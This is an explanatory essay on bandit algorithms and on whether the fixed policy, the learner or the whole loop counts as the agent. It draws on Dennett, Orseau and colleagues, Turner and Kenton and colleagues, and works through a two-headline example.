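# Where agency resides in a bandit loop: the policy, the learner or the whole system

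## The parts of a bandit loop and the three candidates for the agent

A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options when it can learn how good each one is only by trying it. News sites use such algorithms to pick headlines, shops to set prices, and advertisers to place ads. The software shows someone an option, records what that person does, and adjusts what it shows next. People disagree about which part of this arrangement, if any, should be called the "agent". It could be the rule that picks the option at a given moment, the procedure that revises the rule, or the whole system, including the users. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the parts connect, and harder still because "policy" and "agent" each have several meanings in the field.

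### The bandit problem

The bandit problem is named after slot machines, which were once called "one-armed bandits." A gambler has a limited number of pulls on a row of machines that look alike but pay differently. William R. Thompson wrote the first paper on the problem in 1933, with medical trials in mind. He thought it was cruel to run a trial without shifting patients away from a treatment that already looks worse.

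*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the standard form of the problem, which has K options, called "arms", and T rounds. In each round the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but gets no information about the rewards the other arms would have given. Each arm has its own fixed reward distribution, which is unknown at the start. The aim is to maximize the total reward over the T rounds. In one of the book's running examples, a news site, each headline is an arm, each visitor is a round, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click.

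The problem is hard because the algorithm's choices determine its data. An algorithm that always shows headline 1 gets no data on whether headline 2 is better, but one that keeps testing headline 2 loses clicks if headline 2 is worse. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes collecting informative data and earning high reward as competing goals. These goals are usually called exploration and exploitation.

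In a contextual bandit, some information arrives before each choice, such as the visitor's age or location, or the time of day. MIT's *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a chapter of course notes, describes this as a separate bandit problem for each possible situation. There may then be no single best headline, and the algorithm has to learn a mapping from contexts to headlines.

Both versions usually assume that showing a headline today does not change who visits tomorrow or what they will like. TensorFlow's *Tutorial on Multi Armed Bandits in TF-Agents*, a guide to a reinforcement learning software library, treats this as the main difference between bandits and reinforcement learning in general, where actions do change later situations. The assumption may not hold for real users, but it means that a bandit algorithm does not need to plan ahead.

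To compare algorithms, theorists use regret. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) explains it as the amount lost by not playing the best arm at each step. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu(a_t)$ the average reward of the arm chosen in round $t$, then

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Suppose the best headline draws clicks from 10% of visitors and another draws 6%. If a site shows the weaker headline on 200 of 1,000 visits and the best one on the rest, its regret is 200 × 0.04, or 8 clicks. Computing regret requires the true click rates, which the algorithm doesn't have, so it is measured by an outside observer and not by any part of the loop.

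### How the common algorithms choose

Epsilon-greedy, the simplest policy, shows a random option with some small probability ε and otherwise shows the one with the best average reward so far.

UCB ("upper confidence bound") needs no randomness. It scores each option by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the average reward so far, then shows the option with the highest score. In Slivkins's version the bonus is $\sqrt{2 \log T / n}$, where $T$ is the total number of visits and $n$ is the number of times the option has appeared. If $T$ is 1,000, headline A, shown 300 times with a click rate of 50%, scores 0.50 + 0.21 = 0.71. Headline B, shown 100 times with a click rate of 40%, scores 0.40 + 0.37 = 0.77. The next visitor sees B despite its lower click rate, because B has been shown fewer times and its click rate is more uncertain.

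Thompson sampling starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the options' click rates, and updates it as rewards come in. For each visitor, it samples a click rate for every option from the current distribution and shows the option with the highest sampled rate. An option that is probably bad but might be good is therefore still shown occasionally.

In an A/B test, by contrast, the site splits its visitors at random between two versions, waits until the test ends, and then gives everyone the winner. The corresponding bandit algorithm, which Slivkins calls "explore-first", tries each arm a set number of times and then plays the best one for all remaining rounds. The site uses the test results only once, to pick the winner at the end, and later data doesn't change that choice.

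These differences in exploration affect regret. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), which uses UCB and Thompson sampling as baselines, reports that regret for both grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, while for epsilon-greedy it grows as $T^{2/3}$ even at the best setting of a constant ε. Explore-first has the same $T^{2/3}$ rate. For a million visits, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, before constants and logarithms. Epsilon-greedy has the faster-growing regret because its random showings are as likely to go to a hopeless option as to a promising one.

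### Once round a deployed loop

Textbook bandit algorithms update after every round. This is hard for a site that answers thousands of requests a second, so engineers divide the job among several machines. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes one such system, Microsoft's Decision Service, which ordered the news stories on the MSN homepage. Its loop of exploring, logging, learning and deploying is general enough to serve as the model here.

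The loop starts when a visitor requests the homepage. The context comes with the request and includes age, location and previously clicked topics for logged-in visitors, but only location for everyone else. Editors have already supplied the candidate articles, typically a few dozen.

A policy on the front-end server, the machine that answers the visitor, then picks an article. MSN used epsilon-greedy with ε at 33%. If there were ten candidates, each would have a 3.3% chance of being picked at random, and the current favorite would have another 67%, for a total of 70.3%. The software draws one article using these probabilities and records the context, the article, the probability of showing it, and an ID for the policy in use.

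The visitor clicks or doesn't. Clicks can arrive late and by a separate route, so the logging service at MSN waited ten minutes before attaching the outcome to the record. If no click arrives in time, such a system fills in a default reward, such as 0.

The update rule runs next, on a back-end machine. The old policy's favorites fill most of the log, so the update rule uses the recorded probabilities to correct for the imbalance. The simplest correction, inverse propensity scoring, divides each reward by the probability of the choice that led to it. A click on an article with a 3.3% chance of appearing counts as about 30 clicks, and a click on the favorite counts as about 1.4. With these weights, the update rule can estimate how another policy would have done with the same visitors without running it, as long as every article had some chance of appearing. Agarwal and colleagues cite a figure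 of a billion policies evaluated with the data that 21 A/B tests would need.

Finally, the new policy goes live. MSN's servers received a new one every five minutes. Each policy changes which articles people see, which changes the clicks in the log and therefore the next policy.

Between two deployments, the component that chooses the articles doesn't learn. Slivkins, one of the Decision Service's developers, describes it as a fixed policy that runs in the front-end. The policy is randomized, but within one five-minute window its odds are the same for every visitor with the same context and candidate articles. Learning happens elsewhere, at a slower pace. In a deployed system, choosing and updating can run on different machines, although they are easy to treat as one thing in a textbook implementation of UCB, where they sit together in a few lines of code.

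Engineers also use "loop" as a working term. Microsoft's *Personalizer frequently asked questions* is a set of help pages for a cloud service that Microsoft scheduled for retirement on 1 October 2026. In it, a customer who has changed a setting asks why "my loop" no longer learns as well. Customers configure a loop in this sense, so the word seems to cover the software but not the people who click.

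### What "policy" and "agent" refer to

Bandit theorists often use "policy" for a map from the entire history of choices and rewards to the next choice. LeanBandits' *Stochastic multi-armed bandits*, a formalization of the theory, defines a policy as a map from the previous pulls and rewards to the distribution of the next arm. Under this definition, UCB is itself a policy, and it remains the same policy from the first visitor to the last even as its behavior changes.

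Engineers more often use "policy" to mean the map from context to option that is currently on the server. In that sense, a system running UCB goes through many policies, with a new one whenever the averages change enough to alter a choice. Many theorists also use the word this way, at least for contextual bandits. Course notes from the University of Washington describe a learner that has a set of maps from context to action and must find a good one. The MIT notes use both senses within two pages. They first say that the learner has to find a policy that maps states to actions, and then describe a reinforcement-learning algorithm as "a kind of a policy that depends on the whole history".

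So a person who claims that the policy is the agent could have either of two quite different things in mind. It helps to fix some terms:

- A fixed policy is the snapshot, a rule from context to option that no longer changes.
- The update rule is the procedure that turns logged choices and rewards into the next policy.
- The learner is the update rule while it is running, together with its memory and the succession of policies it produces.
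- The whole loop is the learner plus the users who respond, the logging that records rewards, and the jobs that retrain and redeploy.

The learner, like the policy, is a fixed rule if the whole history counts as its input. Whether the two are really different kinds of thing is a separate argument.

"Agent" also has more than one meaning. In the TensorFlow library, a policy maps an observation to an action, and an agent is the component that changes the policy based on training samples. That is close to "learner" as defined above. In bayesianbandits, a Python library, an "Agent" combines the arms, a learner for each arm, and a policy. "Policy" there has a third and narrower meaning, the rule that selects an arm using the learners' current estimates. A programmer who wants UCB in bayesianbandits passes it to the Agent as the policy, whereas TensorFlow's library has a contextual version of UCB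 in its agents folder.

Programmers chose these names to label their components, so the names aren't evidence about agency. Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that the field has canonical mathematical models of an environment, including the bandit and the contextual bandit, but no canonical model of an agent. The paper's explanation is that researchers have concentrated on problems and treated the agent as a means of delivering solutions. A bandit textbook can therefore define the problem exactly and still leave open what the agent is.

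### Two headlines, two visits

A small example makes the candidates easier to compare. A site has two headlines, A and B, and will receive two visits. There are two possible worlds. In world 1, visitors click A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. In world 2, the rates are reversed. There is no context, and nobody at the site knows which world it is.

One option is a fixed rule that always shows A. The other is a small learner that shows a random headline on the first visit, repeats it if the visitor clicked, and switches if the visitor didn't.

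The fixed rule averages 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 clicks in world 1 and 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 in world 2. In world 1, the learner chooses the first headline by coin flip, between A with a 90% click rate and B with a 10% click rate, so the first visit averages 0.5 clicks. If A is shown first, there is a 90% chance of a click, after which A stays. If B is shown first, there is a 90% chance of no click, after which A replaces it. The second visitor therefore sees A with probability 0.9, and the second visit averages 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 clicks, for a total of 1.32. The learner's total is the same in world 2, where the two click rates are swapped. The best possible score in either world is 1.8, so the fixed rule's regret is 0 in world 1 and 1.6 in world 2, while the learner's is 0.48 in both.

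| | Expected clicks, world 1 | Expected clicks, world 2 | Regret, world 1 | Regret, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (always A) | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Small learner | 1.32 | 1.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

In world 1 the fixed rule beats the learner by a fair margin. Learning can lose clicks, and a high click count doesn't show that any learning took place. If the two worlds are equally likely, the fixed rule averages 1.0 clicks and the learner averages more. The two break even when the probability of world 1 is 70%, so a site more confident than that should always show A. An A/B test that gave each headline one visit would average 1.0 clicks in either world, but would have no visits left in which to use the result.

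The small learner is cruder than the algorithms above. After a click on A, it always shows A again. Thompson sampling, starting from even odds on the two worlds, would assign world 1 a probability of 0.9 after that click, and so would show A again with probability 0.9. But the small learner has the two things that matter for the comparison, a memory and a rule for acting on it.

Suppose the first visitor sees A and clicks. The learner's current snapshot is now "show A", which is identical to the fixed rule. Someone who inspected only the server before the second visit could not tell the two sites apart. The sites still differ in what happens after a visitor fails to click, and in what would have happened if the first visitor had ignored the headline.

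The fixed policy is "show A", or whatever snapshot the server holds. Anyone who says this policy is the agent has to explain how it can count as pursuing clicks when it would keep showing A in world 2, where A's click rate is 0.2.

The learner is the repeat-or-switch procedure as it runs, including its memory of one visit. It does equally well in both worlds because its second choice depends on what the first visitor did. That dependence may make the learner an agent, or the learner may be only the process that produces one.

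The whole loop also includes the visitors and the record of their clicks. The chance that the better headline is on screen starts even and reaches 90% by the second visit in either world. The learner could not achieve this without the visitors' responses. Treating the whole loop as the agent therefore requires deciding whether the visitors are part of the system that optimizes or part of what it acts on.

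## The view that the fixed policy is the agent

The fixed policy is an obvious candidate for the agent because it is the part that acts. On MSN, it picked the articles, while the update rule never interacted with visitors. Picking articles is not enough to make something an agent, since a coin toss could also do it and nobody would call the coin an agent. Calling the policy an agent also requires some reason to think that its choices are directed at a goal, and the best-known reason comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

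### Agency as a matter of prediction

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it works as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

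Dennett thinks that a system really has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts much of its behavior. This test suits a bandit policy, which may be only a file of numbers, because it doesn't require anyone to find beliefs inside the system first.

He does rule out trivial cases by requiring the stance to supply predictions that the observer didn't already have. Someone could say that a lectern believes it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the person already knew that and chose the belief and desire to fit.

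Dennett also denies that agency depends only on the observer. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict the stock market from the motions of particles. They would still miss something if they didn't see that many different finger movements could have placed the same order for shares. Similarly, two policy files with different numbers might pick the same article for every reader. Someone who only did the arithmetic could miss that both files pick articles people click.

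On this account, agency comes in degrees. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on Dennett for people who work on AI safety, recommends debating how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent, rather than whether it is one.

Dennett's intentional stance makes a fair amount of sense for the MSN policy. An editor who knows the readers could guess which article the policy will show a football fan without opening the policy's file. Because the site shows some articles at random, the editor would be right at most 70.3% of the time with ten candidates, but Dennett doesn't require precise predictions. He points out that in chess the stance often can't identify the opponent's next move, yet it narrows a long list of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen.

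### From AlphaGo to two headlines

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers an example of a fixed policy that pursues a goal while only reacting to what is in front of it. The example is the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can choose a move directly from the position on the board, and it plays well even without the program's search through possible continuations. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and informative about its moves.

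The two-headline rule, by contrast, is just "show A", which is already as short as a description can get. A goal-based description has to add a belief, as in "it wants clicks and believes that A gets more of them", and still predicts only "show A". Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The headline rule has a weaker case for being an agent than the thermostat, which at least does different things at different temperatures.

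Orseau and colleagues also turned the comparison into a calculation. They describe a "device" by which output follows each input, and an "agent" by its goal and error rate. The observer calculates how probable the observed behavior is under each description, then applies Bayes' rule, starting from even odds. In their tests, a marker moved around a small grid containing colored balloons. When it moved in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favored "device" by more than 100 million to one. It also favored "device" when the marker followed the walls, though an observer might say that the marker wanted to avoid them. It favored "agent" when the marker headed straight for a balloon, and also when it took a clumsy route of 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. The experimenters could choose the marker's path themselves, so the result depended on the path and not on any mechanism inside the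 marker.

They didn't consider headlines, but their formulas carry over easily. With two options, both descriptions use the same function,

$$f(m,n) = \frac{m!\,n!}{(m+n+1)!}.$$

For the device description, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of times A and B appeared. The observer computes $f$ separately for each context and multiplies the results. For the agent description, with clicks as the only goal, $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of better and worse choices over all visits. If "always A" serves ten visits in world 1, A appears ten times and B never does, and all ten choices are the better ones. Both descriptions give $f(10,0) = 1/11$, so the odds remain even. More visits don't change the odds, since the two counts always match.

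Now suppose the site serves ten cities. A does better in five of them and B in the other five, and a fixed policy shows each city its better headline. After one visit from each city, the probability of the policy's choices under the device description is $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, because that description treats every city as a separate case. Under the agent description it is still 1/11. The probability that the policy is an agent rises to 99%. The policy is as fixed as the two-headline rule and doesn't look ahead, but a single goal now explains its responses to ten cities. The AlphaGo example therefore supports the policy view for policies that respond to many contexts, but not for "always A".

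In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) defends a similar condition without the arithmetic. He argues that goal talk is legitimate only when it unifies behaviors that would otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, the trigger fully explains the behavior, and mentioning wants adds nothing. If it gets food in many ways, in response to many kinds of input, the food may be all that connects them. The policy "show A to whoever arrives" is like the tentacle-waving. A news policy with dozens of articles and many kinds of readers has a better claim to having a goal, although a skeptic could reply that "show the article with the highest score" is a single rule too.

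### Turner's objection to the word

Dennett's test can be applied without knowing how a policy works internally. Alex Turner (2023), in *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, wants that knowledge before anyone calls a reinforcement learning (RL) policy an "agent". Turner, an AI safety researcher, believes that agentic systems account for most of the risk of human extinction from AI, so he cares which training methods produce them. He compares researchers who call every trained policy an "agent" to a detective who calls one of the suspects "criminal", because both assume the answer to the question they are investigating. The word "policy" describes what the trained system does without implying how it does it.

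Turner accepts that a policy could be an agent, but he would call its computation agentic only if someone has found that it chooses its output by searching a few steps ahead for something it represents internally as a goal. He also notes that researchers were calling policies "agents" by 1995, before deep learning, so the name can't reflect a discovery about what training does to large neural networks. He leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning helps produce goal pursuit, but he doesn't find the evidence conclusive.

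Turner and Dennett differ over AlphaGo's policy network. For Dennett, the network's play alone justifies taking the intentional stance toward it, while Turner's criterion leaves the question open until somebody knows how the network computes its moves. They don't differ in this way over the policy "always A". Its workings are fully known and include no search or represented goal, and attributing a goal to it doesn't help predict its actions.

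Several commenters on Turner's post wanted to keep the word "agent". One thought it easier to keep saying "RL agent" and to add, when it matters, that such an agent is often just a bundle of reactions. This commenter saw changing an established term as a very large drawback. Turner replied that readers could switch on their own, as he had for a month without confusing anybody. Another commenter called the proposal "needlessly pedantic and a losing fight" and compared it to telling biologists to stop using "matrix" because mathematicians mean something else by it. This commenter added that "policy" can't always replace "agent", since several identical agents may share one policy. Turner answered that he wasn't demanding that the field change its vocabulary.

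A commenter called Max H made the more basic complaint that calling a policy an agent is a type error, because a policy is a function, and a function does nothing until something runs it. For Max H, the candidate for agency is the system that repeatedly runs the policy, with the policy's inputs and outputs connected to an environment. When asked whether an agent would then stop being an agent while asleep, Max H replied that a sleeping person still has running processes and can wake up, whereas source code that nobody runs is only a description. Turner found this interesting but wasn't sure the distinction was worth making.

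In a bandit, the fixed policy is probably the agent, but this view is defensible only if "policy" means the policy running on a server and choosing headlines for visitors as they arrive. A policy file in storage shows nobody a headline, and two sites could run copies of the same file for different readers.

Another comment gives a reason to expect policies trained by reinforcement learning to have internal goals. Rewards in such training are often rare and delayed, so a system has to learn useful intermediate steps and may acquire internal goals as it does. The argument is much weaker for bandits, where every choice gets its own reward and the problem doesn't require planning ahead.

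One critic granted that Turner had a point but thought he took it too far, because reinforcement learning and agency are more closely connected than he allows. The critic offered two definitions of an agent. The first, based on how an agent works, requires it to learn a model of its environment, use the model to plan towards a goal, and carry out the plan. The second, based on outward behaviour, requires it to pursue a goal effectively in a wide range of environments that it doesn't know in advance. An algorithm that keeps learning while in use could meet either definition, though the critic warned that a poor one might not. A trained policy that is no longer updated may well fail both, unless it can learn from what it observes during use. The reply therefore mainly supports calling the learning algorithm an agent, rather than the fixed policy.

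### Moving the rule to world 2

Under the outside definition, we can test the rule that always shows A by moving it from world 1 to world 2. It still shows A, and its average over two visits falls from 1.8 clicks to 0.2. An observer who predicted its choices from the goal of getting clicks would expect B and be wrong every time, while one who had read the rule would always be right.

The formulas of Orseau and colleagues give different results after the change. If the rule serves ten visits in world 1 and then ten in world 2, the device description assigns a probability of 1/21 to the 20 A's. The agent description assigns a far lower probability to ten better choices and ten worse ones, so the odds against "agent" reach about 185,000 to one. If tastes reverse in every city and each sends a second visitor, the ten-city policy's probability of being an agent also drops, from 99% to about 1.5%.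 An observer could restore even odds for "always A" by deciding that its goal was to have A on the screen all along, but the same reasoning attributes to the lectern a desire to stay where it is.

Defenders of the policy can answer that many accepted agents fail outside the conditions that shaped them. Dennett himself says that nobody is perfectly rational and that the intentional stance works well but not perfectly. Bennett discusses an animal that catches flies but sometimes takes in a fly-sized piece of bark blown past by the wind. His account of goals allows for such errors because it requires only that the animal move in a way that would probably get it food in the situations that this one resembles, given what it can perceive.

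The fixed rule cannot distinguish world 2 from world 1, because clicks go to the logging service and never reach the policy. The calculation above is therefore harsh, since the observer judges the rule as if it knew the click rates. A test proposed in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) is more favorable to the view's defenders. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. The test checks whether a system's dynamics are consistent with those of a rational agent that has beliefs about the hidden part and acts optimally on them, rather than which stance predicts better. Even in world 2, "Always A" can be read this way, as the behavior of a rational click-seeker that started out thinking world 1 more likely and never learned whether anyone clicked.

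This answer works against anyone who requires an agent to do well everywhere. If someone changed the rules of Go so that the player with less territory won, AlphaGo's policy network would presumably keep playing for more territory, and few people would conclude that it had never played to win. The same reasoning applies to the ten-city policy, because its goal explained ten different successes before tastes changed.

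"Always A" has no such record. The fly-catcher catches flies in various places before the bark fools it, but the rule never switched to B on a visit when B would do better. Even in world 1, attributing the goal to the rule gave an observer no information beyond "show A". The move to world 2 only makes this easier to see. We can read the rule as a rational but uninformed agent, but this is little evidence that it is one, since we could read a lectern that can't perceive anything the same way.

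The richer policies still pose a difficulty. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* notes that one could also require a goal-based model to predict a system's behavior outside familiar conditions, but that building such a model takes further assumptions about how the system works inside. For the ten-city policy, the crucial fact is that it is frozen. An observer who doesn't know this will wrongly expect it to adjust when tastes change.

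Dennett's discussion of the thermostat supports the same conclusion. He imagines giving it more senses and more things to do, until it becomes hard to move it to a different environment without changing its internal organization. Dennett writes that such a system will in effect notice a change in its environment and move into a new state that works there. A fixed policy can choose a different article for a new visitor, but it has no state that registers a change in what visitors like. On MSN, such a change could affect the choice of articles only through the next policy.

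## The view that the learner is the agent

People who consider the learner the agent think that an agent, unlike something that merely happens to behave well, can respond when readers' tastes change. A fixed policy may still choose good headlines, but only because of the learning process that produced it, and that process would have led to a different policy if readers' tastes had been different.

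### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a formal definition, in which an agent is a system that would switch to another policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would pick another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe may also get the best possible result, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

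The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise. The mouse chooses a direction, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the other way. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities are reversed, and a mouse that knows this will go left.

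The formal version needs two kinds of variable. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as the direction the mouse chooses, the square it reaches and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on the things that influence it. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its direction.

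An experimenter who moves the cheese on a single run changes an object-level variable, and a mouse that learns only from earlier runs can't adjust to it. Moving the cheese on every run changes a mechanism. To test for agency, the experimenter changes a mechanism, waits until any learning has settled, and checks whether the decision rule has changed too.

Many things respond to their surroundings without doing so for the sake of a result, so a changed rule isn't enough. The experimenter also stops the mouse's choice of direction from influencing where it ends up. A mouse that was after cheese then has no reason to care where the cheese is, and its rule should stop responding to the cheese's location. A similar intervention identifies the goal. When the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way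 to get cheese.

Kenton and colleagues analyze a bandit in an appendix. Their diagram has an arrow from the mechanism for rewards to the mechanism for choosing an arm, because the reward mechanism affects the first round's reward, which affects the policy for the second round. The diagram merges the two rounds into one, so the arrow can seem to run backwards, from a reward to the choice that came before it. Their procedure labels the arm a decision and the reward its goal.

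### Swapping the click rates

The test also applies to the two-headline example, which has two rounds. The mechanism to change is the pair of click rates, and moving from world 1 to world 2 reverses them. To cut the choice off from its effects, we can assume that visitors click equally often whichever headline they see. The table gives the chance that the second visitor sees A.

| | World 1 | World 2 | Clicks unrelated to headline |
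|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule (always A) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Small learner | 90% | 10% | 50% |

The fixed rule stays the same in every column, but the learner's second choice follows the swap. The learner also passes the further check. If every visitor clicks with probability $r$ whichever headline is shown, the chance of showing A second is $0.5r + 0.5(1-r)$, which is 0.5 for any $r$. The learner therefore responds to click rates only when its choice of headline affects clicks.

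Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning (RL) more broadly. They count the training process as an agent and say that the learned policy "in general" isn't one, because after training it won't adapt to a change in what its actions do. Since they say only "in general", a frozen policy that can detect such a change from its inputs might still count as an agent.

This conflicts with the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, which gave the ten-city policy a 99% probability of being an agent. The ten-city policy is frozen, so it fails the swap test, just as "always A" does. Kenton and colleagues make two criticisms of the earlier approach. It reveals little about a system with only a couple of possible behaviors, since any description of them is already short. It also considers only the system's actual behavior, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe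 as an agent. The first criticism fits "always A", because its odds of being an agent never moved from even. The second is a fair worry about the ten-city policy, whose good choices could in principle be luck.

Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents even when they are uninformed, because humans would usually adapt if suitably informed. An editor who always runs A would switch after reading a memo about the new click rates. The fixed policy "always A" has no input through which it could receive that news. This is the best reason to reject the defence that the policy is only an uninformed agent.

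The swap also has to hold from the start. Suppose a learner ranks headlines by average clicks, and headline A has 900 clicks from 1,000 showings when the rates reverse. At its new 10% rate, A needs another 1,000 showings before its average falls even to 50%. An A/B test is more extreme, because a swap after the test changes nothing, although the same swap beforehand would change which headline wins. Some software lets engineers make old data count for less, and bayesianbandits' *Separating Inference from Decisions* mentions such a setting for the learner's memory.

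### Doing well in many environments

A learner can adapt to the click rates without adapting well. For example, a reversed learner switches headlines after a click and repeats them after no click. It shows the second visitor A only 10% of the time in world 1 and 90% of the time in world 2. Its behavior changes with the click rates, so it passes the swap test, but it reliably moves towards the worse headline. One could say its goal is to avoid clicks. Calling a learner an agent that pursues clicks therefore requires checking how well it gets them, as well as whether it adapts.

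Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research group on the mathematical theory of learning and AI alignment, thinks that making the idea of a "mind" precise means thinking about learning algorithms. Kosoy classifies these algorithms partly by what they learn, what feedback they get and what counts as success, and includes reinforcement learning among the agentic kinds. Kosoy was also the critic who answered Turner by defining an agent as something that pursues a goal effectively in a wide range of unfamiliar environments. On that definition, the case for agency is stronger when a system learns online, while it is in use, and weaker but still present when training ends before use begins. MSN's system, which gets a new policy every five minutes, is close to the online case, while an A/B test clearly separates learning from use.

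Bandit theory makes "does well in many environments" precise with regret guarantees, which put an upper limit on regret in every environment in a class, such as all possible pairs of click rates. For UCB and Thompson sampling, this limit grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ visits, so regret per visit shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

No fixed rule can have such a guarantee, even if only the two worlds are possible. Suppose a rule shows A with the same probability $p$ on every visit. Its regret over $T$ visits is

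$$0.8(1-p)T \ \text{ in world 1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8\,pT \ \text{ in world 2}.$$

A fixed rule's regrets in the two worlds add up to $0.8T$, so at least one of them is $0.4T$ or more. Over 1,000 visits, every fixed rule loses at least 400 clicks in one of the worlds. A snapshot of the policy can have zero regret in the world that suits it, but a low limit on regret that holds in both worlds has to apply to the learner, the procedure that produces the snapshots.

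The guarantee also implies that the learner passes the swap test. If regret per visit shrinks to zero in both worlds, the learner must end up showing A almost always in world 1 and B almost always in world 2. But a learner can pass the swap test without meeting the guarantee. If the small learner keeps using its repeat-or-switch rule, it loses 0.4 clicks on average on the first visit and 0.08 on each later one, or about 80 over 1,000 visits. That is far less than the 400 lost by the best fixed rule, but the loss stays at 0.08 per visit because the learner remembers only the last visitor. The reversed learner loses about 720. All of these learners adapt, and regret measures how much they differ in pursuing clicks.

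Regret guarantees are limited as evidence of agency. The standard ones assume that click rates stay fixed, so they don't cover the learner that has already shown A 1,000 times when users' tastes reverse. They also measure success by a reward that somebody chose.

The way researchers talk about learning may make the learner easy to overlook. Abel and colleagues list among the field's dogmas the habit of treating learning as finding the solution to a task, rather than as adaptation. If the goal is a solution, the finished policy is what matters and the learner is only a means of producing it, whereas adaptation need not end in a finished policy.

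Usage of "agent" is mixed. A commenter on *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* quotes the textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which defines a policy as the learning agent's way of behaving at a given time. This suggests that the agent is something whose policy changes over time, although the same passage also calls the policy the core of a reinforcement learning agent because it is enough by itself to determine behavior, which seems to support the fixed policy. Another commenter thinks "agent" makes the most sense as a name for the policy in training together with its learning method, its exploration tricks and any planning or modeling of the environment.

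### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues apply their definition of an agent to a thermostat, and the result is awkward for the view that the learner alone is the agent. If someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. It doesn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

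The same reasoning applies to "always A". If an editor chose the rule because A was popular, the editor would have chosen "always B" in world 2, so the rule and the editor together pass the swap test. Engineers also wrote the update rule, and would have written a different one for a different job. It isn't obvious why the agent's boundary should include the learner but not the engineers.

One reply uses the paper's own method for finding causal links, which is to change one variable and watch another while holding everything else fixed. If we hold the editor's and the engineers' decisions fixed and swap the click rates, the learner still changes its choice, but "always A" and the thermostat don't. The editor did all the adapting for "always A". The engineers who wrote the learner didn't need to know which headline was better, because the clicks would settle that.

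Another reply is that a larger boundary may contain a second agent with a different goal. Suppose the advertisers on page A leave and clicks on A stop earning money. The learner keeps showing A because visitors still click it. The company would notice the lost revenue and change what the learner is rewarded for. With respect to revenue, the learner is like the thermostat and the company does the adapting, but the learner still adapts to clicks without help. The learner is therefore still an agent even if the company is one too, just as an employee is still an agent when a manager sets the targets.

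These replies make it reasonable to stop at the learner, but they add to the definition. Kenton and colleagues don't say that the smallest system that passes the test is the real agent, and what their procedure labels a decision depends on which variables the modeler includes. They think an analysis meant to detect goal-directed behavior should often include the process that created the system. They use the same approach to ask whether a content recommender influences its users' opinions in a goal-directed way. The training data matters to that question, as well as the finished recommender.

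### Where the goal enters a Bayesian bandit

The other objection is that the part of a Bayesian bandit that learns may only predict. The bayesianbandits documentation divides each choice into what to believe about the world, what to value, and how to decide. The library's "learner" handles only the first. It keeps a posterior, an updated probability distribution over outcomes such as click rates, and trains on the raw outcomes. When the system chooses an option, a separate reward function turns predicted outcomes into values, and a decision rule, such as Thompson sampling, then picks the option.

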